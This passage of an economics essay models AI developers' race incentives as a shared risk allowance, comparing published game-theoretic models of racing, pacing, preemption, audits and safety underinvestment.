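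In these calculations, the newcomer enters whatever the incumbents do. Incumbents that can keep it out have a further reason to use the resource early. *Entry Deterrence in the Commons* (Mason and Polasky, 1994) models a single incumbent whose harvesting costs depend on the size of the stock. The incumbent can make entry unprofitable by drawing the stock down far enough. Their later paper, *Strategic Preemption in a Common Property Resource* (2002), finds that the threat of entry can drive a resource to extinction even where actual competition would have preserved some of it. An AI developer must spend heavily on chips and staff before it uses any of the allowance, so a potential entrant might well stay out if the allowance were nearly gone.

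Keeping others out can also do some good. *Don't Forget to Protect Abundant Resources* (2013) examines several incumbents who together increase their use of a resource to deter entry. Compared with unhindered entry, this increases welfare when the resource is scarce but can reduce it when the resource is abundant, because deterrence then takes a lot of extra use. On that reasoning, rules on who may enter matter most in the early years of an allowance, when plenty remains and the rules seem least urgent.

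*Dynamic Resource Management under Weak Property Rights* studies a non-renewable resource whose owner cannot fully keep out trespassers. Weak protection leads to excessive depletion, and expected changes in the strength of protection distort depletion further.

### Developers with different costs

If one developer gets 10% less benefit than its rivals from every draw, the pace of depletion doesn't change. Under any curve with constant curvature, the handicap reduces the value of drawing now and the value of drawing later by the same proportion, so the developer draws the same percentage as before.

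Costs that do not shrink with the benefit have a different effect. *Some Effects of Asymmetries in a Common Pool Natural Resource Oligopoly* (Benchekroun, Gaudet and Lohoues, 2012) models low-cost and high-cost firms that share a renewable stock and sell in the same market. When all firms have the same cost, there is an equilibrium in which harvests rise linearly with the stock and then level off. Even the slightest difference in cost rules out this equilibrium. In the equilibrium that Benchekroun and colleagues construct instead, nobody harvests when the stock is very low, only low-cost firms harvest when it is somewhat higher, and both groups harvest above that. If the stock is higher still, the high-cost firms immediately reduce it to a level at which both groups harvest.

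Part of this carries over to AI only if there is a limit to how much developers value each unit of a very small draw. In the fishery, the first fish sold fetches a limited price, so a firm stops fishing when that price is less than the cost of catching the fish plus the fish's value if left in the sea. With logarithmic benefit, the value per unit rises without limit as the draw shrinks toward zero, so a high-cost developer never stops entirely. If real developers do have such a limit, the last part of the allowance would go to the low-cost ones.

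High harvesting costs for everyone can prevent overuse. *Harvesting the Commons* (2018) finds that when a population is small relative to its harvesting costs, people use an unmanaged commons at the collectively optimal rate, because the resource is not scarce. Similarly, AI developers would need no rules for dividing a risk allowance so large that they would never come near its limit.

### Why safety research falls short

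Suppose a developer repairs a system already in use, without reducing its benefits, so that it creates 0.0001 less hazard than expected. The pool is then about 1% larger than it would have been. All three developers draw a fixed percentage of the pool, so each can draw 1% more every time from then on. The developer that paid for the repair gets one third of the joint gain.

With three developers, each will reject any repair that costs more than its own gain, even if the three together would gain up to three times as much. If the cost of saving one more unit of hazard rises in proportion to the amount already saved, each of n developers saves only 1/n as much as the planner would have it save. In the logarithmic case, an extra unit of allowance has the same joint value under rivalry as on the planner's path, so the whole shortfall arises because each developer counts only its own share of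 the gain.

The incentive is different for research that gives a developer more benefit from each unit of hazard. A developer that finds such a method and keeps it secret uses the same percentage of the pool as before and keeps the entire gain. Rivalry therefore favors safety work that lets a company do more at the same risk over work that lowers the risk. If the company publishes the method, its rivals gain too, and it again gets only a share of the joint benefit.

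*Games and Resources* (Harstad and Liski, 2012) identifies a separate reason to underinvest. In its model, users choose a technology that the others can observe, then decide how much of a shared resource to extract. If a country builds few windmills, other countries can see that it will need more fossil fuel later, and they respond by burning less. Each country therefore builds too few windmills. For the same reason, users invest too much in equipment that helps them extract, such as fishing boats and drilling technology. Data centers could serve the same purpose for AI developers. But this motive depends on rivals cutting back when they expect heavier use, and in the logarithmic model rivals draw 5% of the pool whatever use they expect.

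Developers may draw on the allowance faster if they expect continuing research to add to it. Suppose that research adds 4% a year to whatever remains. With logarithmic benefit, the developers keep drawing the same percentages, and the allowance shrinks by 11% a year instead of 15%. At η = 2, three rivals raise their combined draw from 3.75% to 6.75% a year, which cancels three quarters of the research gain. The planner would also draw more, but would cancel only half of the gain. *Policy Effectiveness in Spatial Resource Wars* (Fabbri, Faggian and Freni, 2019) describes an extreme version called the voracity effect, in which a higher natural growth rate makes a shared stock grow more slowly.

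A developer would have more reason to leave some of the risk allowance unused if it could reserve that portion for itself. Tornell and Velasco (1992), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Economic Growth*, model interest groups that share a common stock of capital. Adding a less productive asset that each group can hold privately may reduce the overuse. Their example is citizens of poor countries who move money into safe bank accounts abroad, which earn less but which nobody else can withdraw from.

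### What could be measured

The number of developers is the easiest quantity to observe, though it depends on which companies count as serious competitors. At η = 0.8, counting four developers gives a half-life of eight months, while counting five gives a rush. Published model weights add potential users whom nobody can list. Announced investments and chip orders partly reveal who plans to enter.

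A company's patience can be partly inferred from the return its investors demand and how many months of cash it has left. It depends just as much on how soon managers expect a rival to overtake them, which they have little reason to disclose. Accounts also show what a company spends on computing and staff, but the model requires the cost per unit of hazard, which nobody can calculate without first measuring the hazard. Similarly, the cost of a safety research project is known, but how much of the allowance it frees is as uncertain as any other estimate of catastrophic risk.

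Curvature (η) has the largest effect on the results and is the hardest to measure. In principle, an economist could infer it from behavior, because η equals a developer's effective discount rate divided by the rate at which its draws fall. If three rivals with a discount rate of 5% each reduced their draws by 37.5% a year, the leak to competitors would be 25% a year. The effective discount rate would then be 30%, and η would be 0.30/0.375, or 0.8. But this calculation requires a record of draws under a binding allowance, because companies' behavior without one does not show how they would ration a limited amount.

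## When arriving first also wins a prize

In the fish-war model, a developer that uses some of the allowance harms its rivals only by leaving less for them. AI developers also compete for customers, investors and a lasting lead, so a fast developer can take business from a slow one even while most of the allowance remains. A rule that protects each developer's unused share of the allowance does not necessarily remove this other reason to hurry.

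### Adding a prize to the fish-war model

Suppose each developer cares about its lead over its rivals as well as its own draw. Its benefit is the usual ln c plus φ times the gap between ln c and the average ln c of its rivals. Setting φ = 0 gives the earlier model. At φ = 1, a developer gains as much from being 1% further ahead as from a 1% larger draw. The added terms sum to zero across the industry because one developer's lead is another's deficit, so the planner's path does not change.

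The prize does change the rivals' draws. Drawing one more unit is now worth (1 + φ)/c to a developer. Leaving a unit in the pool is still worth 1/(ρS), because a larger pool raises everyone's future draws in proportion and so doesn't add to the developer's lead. Each developer draws until the two values are equal, which means it draws (1 + φ)ρS, and all n developers together draw n(1 + φ)ρS.

With φ = 1, the three developers in the running example use 30% of the remaining allowance a year instead of 15%. That is six times the planner's rate, and half the allowance is gone in 2.3 years.

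If each developer owned a third of the allowance outright, this prize would no longer affect the pace, because rivals could not use what a developer saved and the prize raises the value of early and late draws in the same proportion. But a one-time prize for reaching a milestone first rewards early draws more than late ones, so even a developer with its own share has a reason to hurry. Models of AI races usually include a one-time prize.

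### When only the winner is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind of race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

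Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. These effects balance at s = μ/(en). If μ and e are both 1, the probability of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

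If the two teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the probability of catastrophe rises from 50% to 67%. Adding more teams usually raises the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

In this model the losers' systems do no harm, so there is no common pool of risk. The teams cut corners purely to win.

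### Gan's model of a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a contest in which every developer adds to a shared danger. The model covers a *takeoff period*, which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Developers divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so each developer chooses only its research share x, which stays constant throughout the period.

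Computing power doubles every six months regardless of what developers do, so a slower developer has more computing power at each stage. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% therefore delays arrival by only 4.1 months, from 18 months to 22.1.

A capable model adds hazard every month it is in use, and training a stronger one adds hazard with every step in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise have been. Delay gives this knowledge time to build up but also exposes the world to existing models for longer. In the baseline, the gain in knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so slower development lowers the total hazard. Because the total has no cap, rivalry here both brings risk forward and adds to it, whereas in the fish-war model with a fixed allowance it only brings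 risk forward.

Each developer maximizes

exp(−total hazard) × exp(−rT) × (B + Πp)

- The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe occurs. Each of the N developers adds H(x)/N to the total hazard, where H(x) is the total if all of them choose x. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys every developer's payoff.
- T is the developer's arrival date in months, and r is its monthly discount rate, 0.25%.
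- B is what the company is worth without the prize, Π is the prize, and p is the probability of winning it.

The contest determines p:

p = exp(−κT) / (the sum of exp(−κT) over all developers)

The parameter κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by exp(κ). At Gan's value of 0.075, a developer that arrives a year before each of its two rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. If every developer arrives a month earlier, their chances stay the same.

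### Three hurdles for one more month

Let V now stand for what Gan calls the value of a month, the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would avoid. In the baseline, V rises with the research share, so delay avoids more hazard when developers are going fast. They slow down until V has fallen to the benefit they would lose by waiting another month. When that benefit is larger, they slow down less.

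Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, delay costs the industry only the discounting of its future payoff. Some developer wins the prize in any case. The best common share satisfies

V = r

Now let each developer choose for itself, but award the prize by lottery. A developer that waits a month lowers the total hazard by only V/N, because the other developers create the rest. It still bears the full cost r of its own delay, so it stops slowing down at

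V = Nr

Gan calls the neglected part of the hazard the *hazard externality*. Developers neglect it because they don't count harm to others, which is also why fishing speeds up on a shared ground.

In the actual race, arriving a month earlier also raises p. When all developers are level, the improvement is κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by the prize Π and dividing by the developer's expected payoff, B + Π/N, gives a proportional gain of κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, which Gan sets at one half. Adding r and multiplying by N, as before, gives

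V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, the hurdles are 0.25%, 0.75% and 8.3% a month. The next table adds a fourth case, in which developers compete for the prize but count all the hazard their own research creates.

| | Hurdle, per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
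| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The gap between the race and the common rule is 69 percentage points. If a policy removes the contest first, the probability falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If it removes the hazard externality first, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap.

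The answer depends on which force is removed first, because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard acts as though every private gain from speed were three times as large. By itself, the contest is worth 2.5% a month to a developer, and the hazard externality raises that to 7.5%. Removing the contest first eliminates all 7.5%, but removing it after developers already count all their hazard eliminates only 2.5%. Gan reports an average of 65% over the two orders, though neither order is more correct.

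The common rule serves the developers, since Gan's benchmark leaves out customers and everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe. The 6% probability of catastrophe under that rule is a cumulative hazard of about 0.06, six times the 1% allowance in the running example. A rule may also have to allow for rivals abroad. If it can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best common research share is 7.7% and the probability of catastrophe is still 47%. That limit is realistic for a purely American rule. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from August 2026, China would catch up in about a year if American companies halted.

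### More developers

In Gan's baseline, two developers have a hurdle of 5.0% a month, a research share of 11% and a catastrophe probability of 53%. With three developers, these figures rise to 8.3%, 50% and 75%. With four, they reach 10.6%, 95% (the highest share possible) and 81%. Each newcomer is another rival to beat to the prize, and it reduces the fraction of the total hazard that each developer creates.

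That reduction is an assumption. Gan scales each developer's hazard down as the number of developers rises, so that the total would stay the same if nobody changed speed. If a newcomer instead adds its own hazard and leaves the others' unchanged, the hurdle barely changes. It is 7.5% for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, mainly because more developers add to it. This version is closer to a common pool, in which every entrant makes its own draws.

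In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how the number of firms affects the race when the industry's total resources are fixed. Each firm divides its share between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety. With more firms, the industry as a whole devotes more to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

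In their model, firms expect to gain from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number it makes AGI less safe.

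*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reached a more favorable conclusion about additional rivals. It assumes that the most reckless developer alone determines the danger. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe follows if the loosest choice crosses an unknown threshold. A developer that is more careful than its rivals falls behind without making anyone safer, so they all choose equally loose restrictions.

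In this setting, catastrophe is most likely with two developers, provided they value the prize no more than they fear the catastrophe. With more rivals, being slightly less careful is less likely to win a developer the contest, but a catastrophe is just as fatal to the developer that causes it. In one of Polborn's examples, the probability of catastrophe is 6.7% with two developers, 6.1% with three and under 5% with five. The result does not carry over to an allowance in which hazards add up, where a careful developer reduces the total and a newcomer adds to it even if it is no more reckless than the others.

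### Publication, restraint and audits

If developers published all capability findings immediately, Gan's race would slow to the pace of the common rule. All developers would work from one shared frontier, so nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too, because each developer's research would affect everyone's arrival date and the total hazard in the same proportion. If an industry-wide cut in research would delay arrival by a month and reduce the hazard by V, one developer making its share of that cut would delay arrival by 1/N of a month and reduce the hazard by V/N. It would therefore again stop at V = r.

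Gan treats this as an ideal case. A delay before publication restores part of the contest, private research gives developers a reason to speed up again, and foreign rivals can read what domestic ones publish. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of developers, but publication could help newcomers enter. The AI Futures Project applies similar reasoning more narrowly. It proposes reserving some computing power for safety research and requiring companies to publish the results. A company that used this computing power for capability research would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

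Restraint by one developer achieves much less. If one of the three adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. If the developer cuts its share only to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the probability falls to 68%.

Rivals do not necessarily slow down when one developer holds back. Its restraint makes them more likely to win. A further head start then changes their odds more, which encourages speed, but they already expect a larger payoff, so the same improvement matters less to them. Gan shows that, for small acts of restraint, rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. In the baseline both numbers are 3, so the effects cancel and rivals do not respond until the restraint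 is large. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, a credible commitment to go slowly should lead competitors to slow down too, according to UChicago Harris.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary Joint Commitment that six companies signed in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord calls for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each developer gains as much from going faster as before.

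The audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Developers would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. A common rule with the same safety share would bring the probability down to 4%. Developers would also offset part of the benefit of better safety methods. If safety research became 25% more productive, the probability would fall to 63% if developers kept the same speed, but they would race faster, so it would fall only to 66%.

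This conclusion follows from assuming that audits affect safety work but never delay research. An auditor who could delay a training run would affect speed directly, although the accord sets no penalties for a company that refuses to wait. Gan does not model how well the audits would work.

### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% in the first row of the table are inputs that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" along with the assumption of three companies. Gan then assumes that rivals spend half their computing power on research and chooses κ to produce that result. The high hurdle in the race therefore results from the fit. The calculation does show that, if developers race this fast despite this much danger, discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain it.

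The results depend heavily on the fitted κ. If the contest rewarded speed half as strongly, developers would put 8% of their computing power into research and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If it rewarded speed twice as strongly, they would reach the 95% limit and the probability would be 81%. An economist might estimate κ from how much market share past leaders in ordinary software kept, but their head starts may be a poor guide to a contest over AI that outperforms human scientists.

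Another restriction is that research shares are constant. Each developer in effect sets its schedule in advance and cannot react if a rival pulls ahead, and a rule cannot slow development at some stages more than others. Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same rate however capable current models are, which favors waiting early, while those models are less dangerous. The AI Futures Project argues for slowing down late, when stronger AI could help with safety research. The common rule also depends on continued growth in computing power, which increases about 2,900-fold over 69 months. By the end, 0.06% of the available computing power is more than developers had in total at the start.

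The fit fails if full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes a 50% research share an equilibrium. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk and delay is worth less. With a nine-month takeoff, V peaks at a research share of 16% and then falls. A developer whose rivals choose 50% would do better either by almost stopping or by racing at the limit. If Gan instead keeps κ at 0.075, developers race at 95%, and removing the contest first still closes 91% of the gap. Short takeoffs therefore cast more doubt on the assumed racing speed than on the conclusion about the contest.

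That conclusion is weaker when the danger is lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when done first and 20% when done second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. If the probability is below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality would push developers past a 50% research share even without a contest.

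At 1%, the level in the running example, a month of delay at that share would avoid a hazard of only about 0.06%. This is below even the common rule's hurdle of 0.25%, so developers acting jointly in their own interest would also choose to go faster. Any restraint would have to come from a limit that society imposes. In Gan's model, greater danger makes delay more valuable and slows developers down. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), however, the catastrophe term cancels out of the timing decision. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that high risk rules out perpetual racing.

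## Whether greater danger restrains rivals

A catastrophe would also hurt the developer that caused it, and the fish-war model leaves that loss out. If AI became dangerous enough, developers might slow down even without a rule. Published models differ on whether this would happen.

### Adding fear to the allowance model

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost each developer a fixed amount K, in the same units as its benefit from draws. Every unit of hazard that anyone draws then costs each developer K in expectation. (With a 1% allowance, the small chance that a catastrophe has already happened makes little difference.)

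A developer now draws until 1/c, the benefit of one more unit, equals K plus the value of leaving that unit in the pool. The equilibrium that corresponds to the earlier fixed-percentage rule is

c = (1 − exp(−ρKS))/K

for each developer when S remains. The planner's total draw follows the same formula. As K approaches zero, both return to ρS. Fear therefore slows the planner and the rivals in the same proportion, and at any given remaining allowance three rivals still draw three times as much as the planner would.

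Fear of a catastrophe slows developers only slightly when the allowance is small. If each developer considers the catastrophe as bad as losing 99% of the yield of every future draw, K is −ln(0.01)/0.05, or about 92. In the running example, where the allowance is 1%, each developer then starts only 2.3% slower. With an allowance of 10%, each would start about 21% slower.

Because developers eventually use the whole allowance, holding back only postpones the danger. A developer has more to gain from waiting if the danger shrinks in the meantime.

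### When safety can catch up

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model a danger that waiting can remove. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for *pacing the frontier*, which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government intervention. Their model has five parts:

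- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
- A safety threshold advances at a constant speed g, which lies between 0 and 1.
- The hazard is zero while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard stays level or grows with the distance. Systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, until safety catches up.
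- A firm's profit is exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability), with α greater than β.
- A catastrophe ends both firms' profits forever. They count no other harm.

*Pacing* means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed g. Since the hazard may rise during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an *effective hazard* λ, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The two cutoffs follow from comparing four values, each per unit of a firm's current profit:

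1. If both firms pace, profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without any hazard. This is worth 1/(ρ − g(α − β)).
2. If both race, profits grow at the rate α − β, but the hazard acts like a higher discount rate. This is worth 1/(ρ − (α − β) + λ).
3. If a firm far ahead paces while its rival races, its own progress adds gα to profit growth and its rival's progress subtracts β. This is worth 1/(ρ + β − gα).
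4. If that firm races instead, the value is the same as in step 2.

Comparing steps 1 and 2 shows that pacing together is better than racing together if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). Comparing steps 3 and 4 shows that, against a rival that always races, racing is better than pacing if λ is below (1 − g)α. The second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth without the gain each firm gets from a weaker rival when both slow down.

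With g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The next table adds a discount rate of 3.

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | One firm paces, far ahead of a rival that races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.333 |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.286 | 0.333 |

Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that abandons pacing can get at least as much as it would if both firms raced, whatever its rival does. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but nonstop racing is not, because a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

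If one unit of time is ten years, profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and 5% when both pace, the discount rate is 30% a year, and the cutoffs are hazards of 0.05 and 0.1 a year. At the lower cutoff, the yearly hazard equals the yearly profit growth that firms give up by pacing. In the running example, three rivals start by creating a hazard of about 0.0015 a year. By this standard, fear alone would restrain them only if racing added less than 0.15 percentage points a year to their profit growth.

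In the middle range, one firm can't bring about pacing by setting an example. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that is at the threshold and, on this scale, one year's full-speed progress ahead of its rival. The effective hazard is 0.09 a year. If the leader paces until its rival catches up two years later, and both then race, the leader gets 0.340 per unit of current profit. If it races from the start, it gets 0.345. If it paces and the rival joins it after catching up, it gets 0.370. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do two years later.

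Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favor pacing. Patience matters only if the hazard rises during the race, since patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years. But when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, the racing equilibrium remains even if safety progress is almost as fast as full-speed development. The danger added by racing and the profit lost by stopping are then both small, and they shrink together.

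### When the firms are already past the threshold

Pacing is harder to start from above the threshold, because existing systems create danger throughout the wait. Fudenberg and Koh find that two tied firms pause only if safety is not too far behind. In the example, where the hazard is constant above the threshold, the longest wait they would accept is as follows.

| Hazard per year above the threshold | Longest acceptable wait |
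|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.2 years |
| 0.2 | 2.8 years |
| 0.5 | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 3.0 years |
| 5 | 1.3 years |

Up to a hazard of about 0.5 a year, greater danger makes the firms willing to wait longer. Beyond that, it makes them less willing, because they would probably not survive the wait and prefer to collect higher profits while they can.

### Threats, hidden progress and a bound on disaster

So far, each firm has responded only to the current state, but firms can also respond to a rival's past actions. Under a *grim trigger*, both firms pace until either departs from the path, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every future point on the path. That result holds for many profit functions. With the profits used here, it gives the same lower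 cutoff of 0.05 a year, so the threat doesn't make pacing possible at any lower level of danger. The threat is credible because joint racing is an equilibrium at these hazards.

Responding to the past does not always make firms safer, either. If a firm's gain from its own capability, α, exceeds the discount rate plus the hazard, the firms can do better than pacing by taking turns to race. Each waits while the other develops, and both accept the danger. At low hazards, racing is the only equilibrium outcome even for firms that respond to the past, if they discount the future heavily enough. In the example, the discount rate and effective hazard must total more than 0.5 a year for this to happen. A discount rate of 30% is too low to meet that condition at hazards below the lower cutoff.

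A threat also works only if the rival can see the violation. Suppose each firm's new models stay internal for a period L before it deploys them, and only deployment reveals them, earns profit and creates danger. A firm that secretly races gains a head start of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond. With a constant hazard λ between the cutoffs, the example's longest lag at which pacing still holds is

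L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)]/(1.5 + λ)

in units of ten years. At a hazard of 0.06 a year, pacing fails if the lag is longer than about 11 months. At 0.075 the limit is 2.7 years, and at 0.09 it is 6.1 years. From 0.1 upward, pacing holds at any lag, since neither firm would gain by racing secretly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could report internal progress and so shorten the lag.

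They also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds for every equilibrium that starts with both firms on the threshold. A firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by pausing and relying on its rival's wish to survive. An outcome with too much early danger would give the firms less than this minimum, so it cannot be an equilibrium. The proof requires g above 1/2 and a discount rate above α, which excludes the earlier example.

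The bound is weak at moderate levels of danger. If g is 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, pausing guarantees more than racing does only if the constant hazard is above about 1.4 a year, roughly 70 times the upper cutoff. At lower hazards, the bound is just the probability of disaster if both firms race all the time.

### When the loss cancels

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance scholar David Tan released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players compete to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first to deploy wins a prize V and, in the simplest case, the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose D.

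Let I be 1, π be 0.8 and D be 10. The payoffs are

deploying first: 0.8V − 0.2 × 10 − 1

letting the rival deploy: −0.2 × 10

The expected loss of 2 appears in both lines and cancels, so a player deploys as soon as 0.8V exceeds 1, however large D is. Deployment is profitable for that player only at a higher V, and it benefits the two players together only at an even higher V.

| Loss to each player, D | Players deploy when V reaches | Deployment is profitable for the first player when V reaches | Deployment benefits both together when V reaches |
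|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 11.25 |

Tan calls the range between the second and third columns the "suicide region". When D doubles, the players deploy at the same point, but the range in which they expect to lose by deploying becomes twice as wide. At V = 2 and D = 10, deploying is worth −1.4, which is still better than the −2 from letting the rival deploy.

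Greater danger can also speed up the race if each player thinks its own system is the safer one. In Tan's model, the less safe a player thinks its rival's system is, the stronger its reason to deploy first. A player that believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe, and its rival's only 70%, expects an additional benefit of 0.1 × D from deploying first. With D = 10, that benefit covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for any positive prize.

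Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first keeps the peace. The loss from war therefore counts only against striking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. For the same reason, Tan proposes a rule for sharing the prize and a liability that only the deploying player would pay, which would not cancel out when a player compares deploying with holding back. Tan argues that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

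The cancellation depends on the rival deploying for certain. Suppose instead that if one player holds back, there is a probability q that the other also does, and both then get 0. At V = 2 and D = 10, holding back is better if q is above 30%. At D = 20, it is better if q is above 15%. In general, the required probability is

q = (πV − I)/((1 − π)D)

so any real chance that restraint will spread allows danger to deter. Tan's model includes safety research that makes deployment safer over time, but a player who waits cannot benefit from it, because the rival deploys at once.

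The models also differ on the effect of monitoring. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival's progress sooner always helps to sustain pacing. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both players are far from AGI, but to provoke a last-minute sprint when one learns that the other is nearly ready. In Tan's model the first deployment ends the contest, so neither player can deter a sprint by threatening to respond afterwards.

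### Both results in one game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simpler game, in which danger deters a country from accelerating only if its rival does not accelerate. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, so a country whose rival accelerates loses c whichever pace it chooses.

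With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, one country's expected payoff is:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to baseline | 60 | 44 − c |
| It accelerates | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates, c cancels as in Tan's model, and accelerating gains 16 however great the danger. The 16 is (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected value of the better chance of coming first. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating gains 16 − c. When c is below 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does, like Ostrom's two herders. When c is above 16, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise describes the race between states as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

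In this game, mutual acceleration remains stable however great the danger, because one accelerating country already creates all of the risk. Abraham and colleagues note that the result would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. If each adds c/2, a country facing an accelerating rival can avoid half of the loss by holding back, and it does so when c is above 32. Above that level, restraint is better whatever the rival does, so the race ends.

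They also study a version in which AGI may take many rounds to arrive and countries earn smaller returns along the way. If c is 10, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint is stable over repeated rounds if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and the baseline earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds cumulative risks to a model of the same race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

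What matters most in all these models is how much danger a developer removes by pausing when its rivals do not.

| Model | Danger when one developer holds back alone | Effect of greater danger |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | Unchanged | Does not delay deployment |
| Abraham and colleagues | Unchanged | Makes restraint possible, but the race remains an equilibrium |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Falls only if that developer leads | Makes pacing possible and, at higher levels, ends nonstop racing |
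| Gan | Falls by part of that developer's own share | Slows the race |
| Allowance with a hard cap | Falls now and returns later | Slows draws slightly |

Which row fits AI best depends on the type of catastrophe. If the most capable system is by far the most dangerous, a company in second place removes almost no danger by pausing. Under a shared allowance, many widely used systems each add to the risk, so every company that pauses reduces it somewhat. In both cases, a prize for arriving first makes companies less willing to hold back.

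### Resources that can collapse

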